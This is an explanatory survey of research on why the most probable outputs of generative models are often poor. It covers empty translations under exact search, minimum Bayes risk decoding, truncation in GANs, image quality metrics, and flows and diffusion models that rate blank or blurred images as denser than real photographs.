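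Other networks also had empty modes. Two older designs had them for 47.7% and 41.2% of the sentences, and a larger, carefully tuned Transformer had them for 25.8%. Better models seem to have fewer empty modes, but one sentence in four is still a lot for a system strong enough to enter the competition. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that neural translation depends on "just the right amount of beam search errors".

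### The bias towards short translations

A translation network can give every token a fairly high probability and still give the complete sentence a tiny one. Suppose a good translation has twenty tokens and the network gives each a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. If the network gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001, the empty translation is more probable. A good translation of ten tokens would be far more probable than the empty one, at 0.028, but one of forty tokens would have a probability of less than one in a million.

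A copy of the source benefits in the same way, because each token after the first few has a probability close to 1. With length normalization, the twenty-token translation scores ln(0.7), or −0.36, per token. The empty translation consists only of the end token, so it scores ln(0.001), or −6.9, and ranks lower.

Stahlberg and Byrne tested several ways of correcting for length. Exact search takes much longer with length constraints, so they used only the part of the test set on which it finished in reasonable time. They first required every translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. This ruled out empty outputs, but many translations then came out at only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length, because the network's probabilities favoured short outputs in general, not just empty ones.

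Fixing the length exactly worked much better. The most probable translations of the same length as the beam search outputs had a BLEU score of 37.0, the same as beam search. Using the length of the human reference raised the score to 37.9, though a real system would not know that length. Exact search with length normalization scored 36.4, slightly below beam search. Much of the trouble therefore comes from comparing the probabilities of texts of different lengths.

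In *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel printed many of these fixed-length modes, up to 12 tokens long, for a Chinese–English system. The shortest were fragments, but the longer ones were nearly always fluent and relevant to the source. They also found that, for this system, the probability of an empty translation falls as source sentences get longer, yet empty modes become more common, so the probability of the best full translation must fall faster.

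### Samples that match the data

Stahlberg and Byrne concluded from the empty modes that the model had failed to learn that a translation must convey the source's meaning. Eikema and Aziz (2020) instead argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that one can infer little about the rest of the distribution from a bad mode, so one should judge a model by its samples. ("MAP decoding" is the field's name for searching for the mode.)

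Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions. German had 5.9 million sentence pairs, and the other two had very little data. On sentences held back from training, they compared human translations, samples and beam search outputs by length, word and word-pair frequency, and word order. Samples were usually close to the human translations. Beam search outputs differed more and were usually too short.

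Eikema and Aziz also drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. On the held-back sentences, these samples covered 16% to 58% of the model's probability on average, depending on the language pair. On the test sets, they covered 7% to 9% for German and below 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. The beam search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the German test sentences and for only 5% to 8% of the Nepali and Sinhala ones.

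They did not run an exact search, but they counted empty samples. Depending on the system, 3% to 33% of the test sentences had at least one empty translation in 1,000 samples, and those sentences had 1.2 on average. A probability of one in a thousand or a little less would produce about this result, and the twenty-token example shows that a probability this small can be enough to make the empty translation the mode.

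Their results support the claim that the mode is a poor summary of these distributions, but do not show that the distributions are accurate. Ott and colleagues had found that samples from an English–French model resembled each other less than translations by different people did. The average BLEU between pairs was 28.6 for the samples and 44.5 for the human translations. A model can get lengths and word frequencies right overall and still spread its probability over too many sentences.

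A single sample makes a worse translation than beam search does. On the English–German test set, samples scored 20.5 on METEOR, a measure that gives credit for synonyms as well as exact matches, while beam search scored 34.9. Ott and colleagues had three professional translators compare the output of a beam of five with human references. For English to French, the translators preferred the machine translation in 46.4% of cases and the human one in 42.0%. So some highly probable translations are very good, even though the single most probable one may be useless.

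### Choosing the translation most like the others

Eikema and Aziz proposed to use the samples without relying on any one of them. They turned to the minimum Bayes risk rule, which speech recognition and statistical translation had used since the early 2000s. With N samples y₁ to y_N, each candidate h receives the score

score(h) = (1/N) Σ u(y_s, h), summed over the samples y_s

where u is the similarity measure. The program returns the candidate with the highest score.

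Suppose the samples for "Merci beaucoup" are "Many thanks", "Thanks a lot", "Many thanks indeed" and an empty string. The score for two texts is twice the number of words they share, divided by their total number of words. Averaged over the other three samples, the score is 0.40 for "Many thanks", 0.38 for "Many thanks indeed", 0.24 for "Thanks a lot" and 0 for the empty string. The empty string scores lowest even if it is the most probable single string, because it shares no words with the others. It could score highest only if it made up a large share of the samples.

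The method used 30 samples per sentence, with METEOR as both the similarity measure and the quality metric. It averaged 28.8 over the six test sets, against 28.6 for beam search. It scored clearly higher from English into Nepali and Sinhala, slightly lower in the opposite directions, and lower for German, with 31.5 against 34.9 from English into German. The comparison may favor the method because beam search does not optimize METEOR.

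Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, increased the number of samples from 30 to 405 and found that quality kept rising, both on the measure they used to choose a translation and on BLEU. They saw no equivalent of the beam search curse. A beam of 405 is far too wide for ordinary decoding, but they found that it produced a good list of candidates when the program chose among them by similarity.

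The drawback is the amount of computation, since comparing 405 samples with each other takes about 164,000 comparisons per sentence. Eikema and Aziz reduced this by filtering candidates with a fast measure of word overlap before applying the slower one. Even then, generating and choosing among the samples took about 8,800 seconds in a test where beam search took 194. The gain over beam search was also modest. On an English–German test with three human references per sentence, the filtered method scored 64.5 on the measure it was optimising, against 63.7 for beam search, but 42.8 on BLEU, against 43.0.

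Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that similarity measures that reward brevity produced translations that were too short, while others produced ones that were too long. Minimum Bayes risk decoding also overused common words, because a rare word appears in few samples and so adds little similarity, but it did so less than beam search.

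Minimum Bayes risk decoding did better on failures caused by single bad outputs. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies, roughly half of the beam search translations were copies, compared with fewer than 10% for minimum Bayes risk. It also produced fewer fluent translations unrelated to the source. On text like the training data, however, it came close to beam search but did not surpass it.

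*Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2021) tested methods that try to maximise a quality score instead of probability. Beam search remained the best for scores such as BLEU, which depend on a human reference translation that is unavailable during decoding. The alternatives did better when the score needed only the source sentence and the translation.

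### Translation with large language models

Since about 2023, many translation systems have used large language models, which are trained mostly on general text and on relatively few sentence pairs. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited Koehn and Knowles's challenges using a version of Meta's language model Llama 2 that had been further trained to translate German into English, and concluded that the beam search problem may not apply to such models.

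*An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) compared greedy decoding with beam search in the original LLaMA, a base model, and in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. Beam search consistently improved Alpaca's translations. It also improved LLaMA's translations into English, but when LLaMA translated out of English, beam search made it more likely to write in the wrong language, usually English. The share of such translations rose from 11% to 25% for German and from 22% to 46% for Czech. This resembles the copying that Ott and colleagues found, though text in the wrong language need not repeat the source.

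The curse also persists in dedicated translation models. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that wider beams still lowered BLEU in a multilingual system and again produced output in the wrong language more often. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) tested NLLB-200, a translation model for some 200 languages, from English into 124 of them. A beam of seven improved on greedy decoding for only about half.

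None of these comparisons identifies the mode, because beam search can miss it. Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to models with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and applied it to 1,000 written instructions. The mode was an empty response for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are tuned versions of LLaMA, and their empty modes came mostly from open-ended questions, which have many good answers. Tuning made empty modes rarer, but the researchers also found other poor modes, such as a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of Alpaca's prompts.

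The instructions were not translation tasks, so these percentages do not directly apply to translation. Beam search can work well even when the most probable output is empty, as it did in 2019, so good results with Alpaca or Llama 2 do not show that the most probable translation is good.

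## Truncation in image generators, 2018 to 2026

Beam search improved translations, up to a point, by replacing random samples with more probable text, and engineers found a similar gain in image generators. The truncation trick keeps a GAN's random input close to the centre of its distribution, which makes the pictures cleaner but more alike. Truncation changes only the random input, and a GAN does not compute the probability of a picture, although researchers often say that truncation moves pictures towards the mode.

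### From random numbers to a picture

A GAN's generator starts from a list of Gaussian random numbers called the latent vector. The first layer turns the list into a coarse grid of features, and later layers enlarge the grid and add detail to make a full picture. Similar vectors usually give similar pictures.

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) presented BigGAN, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. BigGAN takes a label, such as a breed of dog, along with the latent vector. At 128 by 128 pixels, the vector has 120 entries and the picture has 49,152 numbers.

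Brock and colleagues used ordinary Gaussian vectors in training. To generate pictures, they redrew any entry farther from zero than a chosen threshold. An ordinary vector of 120 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, lies about 11 units (√120) from the origin. A threshold of 2 reduces the typical distance to 9.6, a threshold of 1 to 5.9, and a threshold of 0.5 to 3.1. At a threshold of 0.04 it is 0.25, so the vectors are nearly identical and each label gives almost the same picture every time.

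Truncation gives the generator inputs that it almost never received in training. Only about one ordinary vector in 270 has all 120 entries between −2 and 2, and only about one in 10^20 has them all between −1 and 1. Some of the larger BigGAN models could not handle such inputs and produced pictures with saturated colours.

To prevent this, Brock and colleagues tried to make the generator change smoothly across the whole latent space. They added a penalty to the training objective for each weight matrix W:

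R(W) = β ‖WᵀW ⊙ (1 − I)‖²

Each entry of WᵀW measures how similar two of the layer's filters are. Multiplying by (1 − I), a matrix of ones with zeros on the diagonal, removes each filter's comparison with itself. The penalty discourages filters from resembling each other without limiting their size. With β = 0.0001, 60% of the models worked with truncation, up from 16% without the penalty.

### Inception Score and FID

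Brock and colleagues measured the effect with two scores, both of which rely on Inception, a network that classifies photographs. The Inception Score is

IS = exp( average over pictures x of Σ_y p(y|x) ln [p(y|x) / p(y)] )

where p(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives label y for picture x, and p(y) is the average of these probabilities over all pictures. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the labels vary from picture to picture. With 1,000 classes the maximum is 1,000, and a generator could reach it by making one easily recognised picture per class.

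The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated pictures with real ones. It uses the network's internal features, a list of numbers that describes what is in a picture. It summarises the features of the real pictures by their mean μ_r and covariance matrix Σ_r, does the same for the generated pictures, and computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

A lower FID is better. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It therefore gets worse both when pictures look wrong and when they vary too little.

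Brock and colleagues tested a range of truncation thresholds and reported the scores at four points, all for images of 128 by 128 pixels. BigGAN-deep is a version of BigGAN with four times as many layers.

| Truncation setting | BigGAN: FID | BigGAN: IS | BigGAN-deep: FID | BigGAN-deep: IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 98.8 | 5.7 | 124.5 |
| Best FID in the sweep | 7.7 | 126.5 | 6.3 | 148.1 |
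| IS equal to that of real photographs | 9.6 | 166.3 | 7.4 | 166.5 |
| Highest IS | 25 | 206 | 25 | 253 |

Light truncation improved both BigGAN's Inception Score and its FID. Stronger truncation kept raising the Inception Score but made FID much worse, because the pictures lost variety. The deeper model had its best FID with no truncation.

The highest Inception Scores of image generators exceed those of real photographs. BigGAN-deep reached 253, while ImageNet photographs score 233 if the classifier was trained on them and 166 if it was not. Generated pictures cannot be more realistic than photographs, so a higher score only means that they are easier for the classifier to label.

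Extreme truncation did not give the highest Inception Score on every dataset. Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN on 292 million photographs with 8,500 labels, and there the score usually peaked at thresholds between 0.5 and 1. They suspect this is partly because many of the labels cover a wide range of pictures. A single central picture may represent such a label poorly, just as the average size poorly represented a category with two clusters of sizes.

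### StyleGAN's average face

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) presented StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* and trained it on 70,000 photographs of faces from Flickr. In its generator, a mapping network first turns the 512-entry latent vector z into another vector of the same length, w. A second network then builds the picture, using w at every stage to set the strength of its features. The entries of w need not follow a Gaussian distribution, which lets the mapping network arrange them so that qualities such as age or hair length change more evenly.

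Karras and colleagues averaged w over many random vectors, then moved each new w towards that average:

w' = w_mean + ψ(w − w_mean)

When ψ (psi) is 1, w' equals w. When it is 0.7, w' keeps 70% of w's deviation from the mean, and when it is 0, every input gives the same w'.

Faces vary most at ψ = 1, including in expression and the direction they face, but some have errors. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) shows one face with a distorted object in front of it and another with flower-like patches on the head. According to *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), faces at ψ = 0.7 still differ in hair colour, hairstyle and eyewear, and those at ψ = 0.3 are of high quality but look very much alike.

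At ψ = 0, all faces become one face, which Karras and colleagues describe as a sort of average of the training photographs. This face was similar across different networks trained on the same data, and moving towards it never seemed to introduce errors. It is sharp, whereas an average of the photographs' pixels would be blurry.

Negative values of ψ produce what Karras and colleagues call an "anti-face", in which qualities such as age, hair length, glasses, viewpoint and often gender flip to their opposites. Values above 1 exaggerate a face's differences from the average. The caricature program that Rhodes, Brennan and Carey used in 1987 did the same with line drawings.

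Karras and colleagues say truncation improves quality because unusual faces are rare in the training data and therefore hard for a generator to learn. The 2020 work on a Gaussianized latent space supports this. The vectors that produced faulty pictures had much larger values than others, especially along the directions in which w varies most, and truncation shrinks these values.

The shape of the latent space may explain why vectors near its centre give realistic faces. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) took 500,000 pairs of latent vectors w that gave realistic faces and generated the faces along the straight line between each pair. Only 2.4% of the lines passed far into regions that gave unrealistic faces. A region that contains the straight line between any two of its points also contains the average of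 its points, so averaging vectors that give realistic faces should usually give a realistic face too.

Truncation towards an average works less well for data that has no natural centre. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) describes a StyleGAN that generated paintings of a requested kind, such as flower paintings. Truncating towards one overall average gradually removed the requested subject, while truncating towards a separate average for each condition avoided this. The average face thus depends on a data set that contains only faces, which Karras and colleagues had also aligned and cropped in the same way.

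### Precision and recall

FID combines quality and variety in one number. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured them separately. They passed 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures through a classifier and treated each picture's features as a point in space. They drew a sphere around each real point, extending to its third-nearest real neighbour, and together the spheres marked out the region of real pictures. They did the same for the generated points.

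precision = share of generated points that fall inside at least one real sphere

recall = share of real points that fall inside at least one generated sphere

Precision estimates what fraction of generated pictures look real, and recall estimates how much of the variety in real pictures the generator can reproduce. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues raised StyleGAN's ψ from 0 to 1, recall rose from zero and precision fell from a high value. Recall is generally well below 100% even without truncation (ψ = 1), so truncation is not the only reason GANs lose variety.

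Precision and recall can both improve even when many of the generated faces become identical. In one experiment, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced a random subset of the vectors w with the mean, which turned those faces into the average face. Precision rose because the average face looks real. The remaining faces still covered the same region, so recall did not fall, and it even rose slightly because of a flaw in how the spheres estimate that region. FID revealed the problem because it depends on how often each kind of picture occurs, as well as on which kinds occur.

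### How a better score can hide lost variety

FID can be good for a class of images with little variety even if the generator misses most of that variety. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN had very low recall but quite good FIDs for lemons and broccoli. For a single feature, FID includes the squared difference between the standard deviations of the real and generated images. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 in real lemons and 0.1 in generated ones, the generator reproduces only a fifth of the spread, but the difference adds only 0.16 to the FID. If the standard deviation in another class is 5 and the generator reaches 4, it reproduces four fifths of the spread, but the difference adds 1.

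The opposite error also occurs. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two StyleGANs with almost the same FID. One made good faces with limited variety, and the other made varied faces, nearly all badly distorted. Truncation usually makes StyleGAN's FID worse, though people tend to find truncated faces cleaner. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023) reports that FID rose from about 37 without truncation to about 81 at ψ = 0.5 on a sample of generated faces.

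Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that researchers usually report FID for the full model but show pictures from a truncated one. The score and the pictures therefore come from different distributions. Karras and colleagues, for example, computed every FID without truncation but used ψ = 0.7 for their main display of faces. They disclosed this, and they truncated only the stages that set the coarse layout, so fine details kept their full variety.

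Variety can also be lost before training. *Instance Selection for GANs* (DeVries, Drozdzal and Taylor, 2020) fitted a Gaussian to the features of each ImageNet class and kept the half of the photographs with the highest density. The densest photographs of red foxes were similar close crops of the face, while the least dense had odd viewpoints or a partly hidden fox. A GAN trained on the densest half had an FID of 12.6, against 21.4 for one trained on all the photographs. Precision rose from 0.66 to 0.77, but recall fell from 0.62 to 0.59.

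DeVries and colleagues compared the generated pictures with the full dataset, so leaving out photographs counted against the model, but the gain in quality outweighed the loss. Training on a random half of the photographs gave no gain, with an FID of 22.8. They acknowledge that the test may favour their method, since the same Inception network chose the photographs and scored the results. Their GAN lost less variety than GANs do under heavy truncation, but the FID alone does not reveal this loss.

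### The centre of the latent space and the densest picture

Brock and colleagues write that truncated pictures approach the mode of the generator's output. The centre of the latent space is the mode of the Gaussian from which z is drawn, but the generator may not map that point to the most probable picture. Like a flow, the generator changes coordinates, which can move the density peak.

In the first section's example of y = e^x, the centre of x gives y = 1, the density of y peaks at 0.37, and the mean of y is 1.65. StyleGAN's w_mean corresponds to 1.65 because it is averaged after the mapping network transforms z. The average face generated from w_mean is therefore not the picture that the most probable z produces, and in general it is not the picture with the highest density.

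A GAN computes each picture from far fewer numbers than the picture has pixels. Without added noise, its pictures therefore lie on a surface in the space of all pictures, where density per unit of volume has no ordinary meaning. One can instead define the highest density per unit of area on the surface. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes polarity sampling, which shifts a trained generator towards or away from the dense parts of this surface. Strongly negative values of its setting ρ lead to the modes, and strongly positive values lead to the least probable regions.

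Flow models compute density exactly, so they allow a cleaner comparison. In *Glow*, Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) trained a flow on celebrity photographs and generated faces at a reduced temperature, multiplying the standard deviation of the noise by a number T below 1. This raises the noise's Gaussian density to the power 1/T² and rescales it. (The paper's formula has T² as the exponent, which would have the opposite effect.) At T = 0.7 the exponent is about 2, the same as for a language model sampled at temperature 0.49.

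Kingma and Dhariwal displayed faces at seven temperatures from 0 to 1 and judged 0.7 the best compromise between quality and variety. The highest temperatures gave noisy pictures, and they suggested that the model might have overestimated the entropy of the data. Faces at T = 0.7 are not typical samples of the learned distribution, because their noise vectors are too close to the origin. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels needs 196,608 noise values, so a noise vector at T = 1 lies about 443 units from the origin, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. At T = 0.7 the distance is about 310.

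Glow's face model used only operations that stretch space by the same amount for every picture, so the density of a face is the density of its noise times a constant. If the noise comes from a fixed Gaussian, the face at T = 0 also has the highest density, at least when density is over pixel values. This may not hold for flows that stretch space by different amounts for different pictures.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found further evidence that the density of z is a poor guide to quality in StyleGAN. Truncating z gave a worse tradeoff between precision and recall than truncating w. The best method they tested treated the values of w as roughly Gaussian and moved only the unlikely ones, each to the nearest point with an acceptable density. This method leaves most faces unchanged, unlike the usual formula.

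### How people judge generated faces

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed people photographs of faces and faces from StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN. Participants classified 48% of them correctly, about as well as by guessing, and rated the generated faces as slightly more trustworthy. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Elizabeth Miller, Amy Dawel and colleagues reanalysed these data and ran new experiments with White faces from the same set. They reported that people judged 66% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51% of the real ones. The participants who made the most errors were the most confident.

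Miller and colleagues then asked 610 people to rate the faces on various qualities without mentioning that some were generated. The generated faces seemed more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable. People had mistaken some of these qualities for signs of a real person. The attractiveness ratings agree with Langlois and Roggman's finding about blended faces. Few real faces are close to average in every respect, so the faces people judged most real were the least like a random draw from the population.

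Truncation could explain this, since it moves every face towards the average. But a generator can also produce overly average faces without truncation, because it learns rare features poorly and its recall is below 100% even at ψ = 1. Miller and colleagues did not compare faces made at different values of ψ, so their experiments cannot separate these causes. They also did not ask which face best represents people in general, which is a different question because a face can pass for a photograph without being the one people would choose as the best example of a face.

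### After GANs

Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* that diffusion and autoregressive models replaced GANs as the standard for large image generators "overnight" when OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in 2022. GANs worked well for faces or a fixed list of classes, but their training became unstable on varied images and captions from the web.

Kang and colleagues built GigaGAN, a billion-parameter GAN that makes pictures from written descriptions, to find out whether GANs could match newer designs. It made a picture in 0.13 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its FID, for which lower is better, was 9.09, compared with 10.39 for DALL·E 2. But they judged DALL·E 2's pictures more realistic and more faithful to the descriptions, and they suggest that the field needs a better measure.

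GigaGAN keeps the truncation trick when generating images from text prompts. Kang and colleagues compare its effect to that of guidance, which pushes a diffusion model's steps further towards the prompt.

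## Images rated more probable than real photographs, 2018 to 2026

A GAN gives no density for its pictures, so Brock and colleagues could not check whether truncated pictures lie near the mode. Researchers can check this for flows and diffusion models. Their highest-density pictures are plainer than real photographs, and some are completely blank.

### House numbers and photographs

The first clear evidence came from attempts to detect unfamiliar inputs. A network that classifies pictures can confidently misclassify a picture unlike any in its training data. In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested training a second model to estimate density and making no prediction for an input whose density is too low.

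Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow, the flow from the previous section. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. Then they computed the density of pictures from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Pictures in both sets consist of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The usual unit is bits per dimension,

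bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

where D is the count of numbers in the picture. Fewer bits mean a more probable picture.

| Glow trained on | Pictures tested | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of a single colour | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST (grey pictures of clothes) | New FashionMNIST pictures | 2.958 |
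| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

The gap between photographs and house numbers is 1.075 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, or about 3,300 bits in total. On average, the model gives a house number about 10^994 times the density of a photograph of the kind it was trained on, so Bishop's safeguard would accept the house numbers.

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave house numbers a higher density than its own data, but a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers. Models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also gave house numbers a higher density than their own data.

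Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in a PixelCNN, which predicts a picture pixel by pixel as a language model predicts tokens, and in a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it. Averaging five Glow models with different starting weights barely changed the gap. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it.

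### Why less varied pictures get a higher density

A flow's log-density is the sum of two terms:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of the noise z, and the second is the correction for stretching. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the first term and much higher on the second.

This made the stretching term the likely cause. Nalisnick and colleagues modified Glow to stretch space equally for every image, which made that term constant. Images of house numbers still had a higher density than photographs.

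They then looked for a cause in the data. House numbers and photographs have roughly the same average picture, x₀. If one approximates the log-density around x₀ by a quadratic curve, the average difference between house numbers (q) and photographs (p) is

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[ ∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p) ]

where Σ_q and Σ_p describe how much the two sets vary and ∇² log p(x₀) describes how the log-density curves around x₀. If x₀ lies near a peak, the density falls in every direction and the curvature is negative. House numbers vary less than photographs, so the second factor is negative too, and the product is positive. In the three colour channels the variances, added up over all pixels, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for photographs. In the rebuilt Glow, this makes the difference positive for practically any values of the network's weights.

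Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. If their explanation is right, pulling every pixel towards mid-grey should raise an image's density, and it did for both datasets. They call the approximation crude, and the result about arbitrary weights covers only the rebuilt Glow, so it does not explain why the PixelCNN and the autoencoder behave the same way.

### A test of typicality

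A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything like a house number, although it gave house numbers a higher density than its own samples. The Gaussian in the first section shows how this can happen, since its density is highest at the centre but samples almost never land there. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues therefore tested whether an input's density was unusually high or low, where Bishop had tested only whether it was too low.

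Their test works on a batch of M pictures. It starts from an estimate Ĥ of the model's entropy, which is the average negative log-density of the training pictures. For each new batch it computes

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − Ĥ |

which measures how far the batch's average lies from the expected value. To set the threshold, Nalisnick and colleagues drew many random batches of size M from pictures they had held back from training and computed ε̂ for each. They flagged a new batch as foreign if its ε̂ was higher than 99% of these.

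| Glow trained on | Foreign pictures | Flagged, batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of the batches that did come from the training distribution.

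The typicality test failed in some cases. A Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same densities as new faces, and the photographs' average was even closer to the entropy estimate Ĥ. No threshold could have caught the photographs without also flagging the faces. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothes gave pictures of letters nearly the same densities as clothes, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letter pictures.

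These results support the idea of typicality less than the table suggests. A standard t-test for a difference between two averages did about as well, flagging 44% of the pairs of house numbers. The typicality test also worked markedly better with Ĥ taken from the training pictures than from the model's own samples, although the typical set by definition describes those samples. In practice, the method checks whether a batch has the same average density as the training data. A variant closer to the Gaussian picture, which measures how far the noise z lies from the shell, flagged only 9% of house-number pairs and 35% of batches of 25.

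### Tracking the density of a diffusion sample

Nalisnick and colleagues compared existing sets of images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024, published at a conference in 2025), Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg searched for the images with the highest probability density that a diffusion model can generate.

They first needed a cheap way to compute density. A diffusion model's network estimates the score, s = ∇ log p_t(x), which is the direction in which the density of noisy pictures rises fastest at noise level t. Ordinary sampling follows the score and adds a little fresh noise at every step. Until then researchers had usually computed a sample's density by switching to a version without randomness, which needs second derivatives and costs about twice as much per step. Karczewski and colleagues proved that, during ordinary sampling, the log-density changes by

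d log p_t(x_t) = −[ f(t) D + ½ g(t)² ‖s‖² ] dt + g(t) s · dW

Here f(t) is the rate at which the noising process rescales the picture, g(t) is the strength of the noise, and dW is the random noise added at each step. Time runs backwards, so dt is negative. The program already has every quantity in the formula, so calculating the density takes no extra computation.

The formula is exact only if the score is exact. With a trained network, the estimate is too high on average, and the excess grows with the squared error of the score. A second estimate, which starts from a finished picture and adds noise, is too low on average. The average difference between the two therefore limits how wrong either can be on average. On two CIFAR-10 models, the new estimate had correlations of 0.996 and 0.999 with the established one.

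### A sampler that seeks high density

The sampler of Karczewski and colleagues first runs ordinary sampling from pure noise down to a chosen noise level t. From there it looks for the single most probable finished picture given the noisy one. They derived an equation that tracks this picture exactly under certain conditions, but each step would cost at least 6,000 times as much as an ordinary one for CIFAR-10, and roughly 400,000 times as much for pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. They therefore dropped the expensive terms, which are zero when the data follow a Gaussian distribution. What remains is ordinary sampling with the noise switched off:

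| Method | Change to the picture in one step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | [f x − g² s] dt + g dW |
| Standard sampling without randomness | [f x − ½ g² s] dt |
| High-density sampling | [f x − g² s] dt |

In ordinary sampling, fresh noise spreads the pictures out and the full-strength score pulls them together. The standard deterministic method adds no noise and halves the score to compensate, so its pictures still follow the learned distribution. The high-density sampler also adds no noise but keeps the full score, which concentrates its pictures in dense regions.

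The high-density sampler is only approximate for real pictures, so Karczewski and colleagues compared its results with ordinary samples. From each noisy CIFAR-10 picture, they generated one picture with the high-density sampler and 512 with the ordinary one. None of the ordinary samples had a higher density than the high-density sampler's picture at any noise level they tried. They also measured density in bits per dimension for several models. The table gives averages and standard deviations, and shows the high-density sampler at the setting that reached the highest density.

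| Model | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.44 ± 0.42 | 0.24 ± 0.27 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 3.16 ± 0.81 | −2.74 ± 0.38 |
| Faces (FFHQ), 256 × 256 | 1.01 ± 0.41 | −4.01 ± 0.96 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 | 0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.15 ± 0.15 |

For faces, the gap is 5.02 bits for each of the 196,608 numbers in an image, so the high-density pictures have about 10^297,000 times the probability density of ordinary ones. A region of such pictures can still hold almost no probability if it is, on average, a little more than 32 times narrower than the region of ordinary pictures in each of those 196,608 dimensions.

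Negative values are possible because the model assigns images a probability density, which has no upper limit. An image whose pixels each take one of 256 levels has a probability of at most 1, so it cannot need fewer than zero bits. A negative value means that the density is concentrated in a region smaller than the rounding of the pixels. Part of the gap therefore exists only in the continuous model, not among images with 256-level pixels.

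### Blank pictures, cartoons and blur

The high-density sampler's output depends on the noise level at which it takes over. Karczewski and colleagues found that high levels lead to blank pictures, moderate levels to cartoon-like drawings, and low levels to blurred photographs. The training data contained no cartoons. The output probably changes this way because a very noisy picture determines almost nothing about the final one, while at a low noise level the layout is already fixed and the sampler can leave out only fine detail.

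Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave similar results, even though Karczewski and colleagues began each prompt with "A photo of". This model runs diffusion on compressed codes instead of pixels, so its density is over those codes.

Each of these pictures is approximately the most probable completion of a particular noisy picture, and none is known to be the mode of the whole distribution. The ranking of the three kinds also varies. For faces, the setting that took over at a lower noise level reached a higher density, while for CIFAR-10 the density kept rising with the noise level. Karczewski and colleagues use "cartoon" to mean a picture with less local detail, and did not test whether the drawings exaggerate their subjects' distinctive features, as caricatures do.

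Blurring real face photographs from FFHQ at six strengths always raised their density, and stronger blurring raised it more. Denser pictures also tended to have smaller files after lossless compression, with a correlation of 97% across 1,344 blurred and unblurred pictures. The size of a losslessly compressed file is a rough measure of how much information the picture contains.

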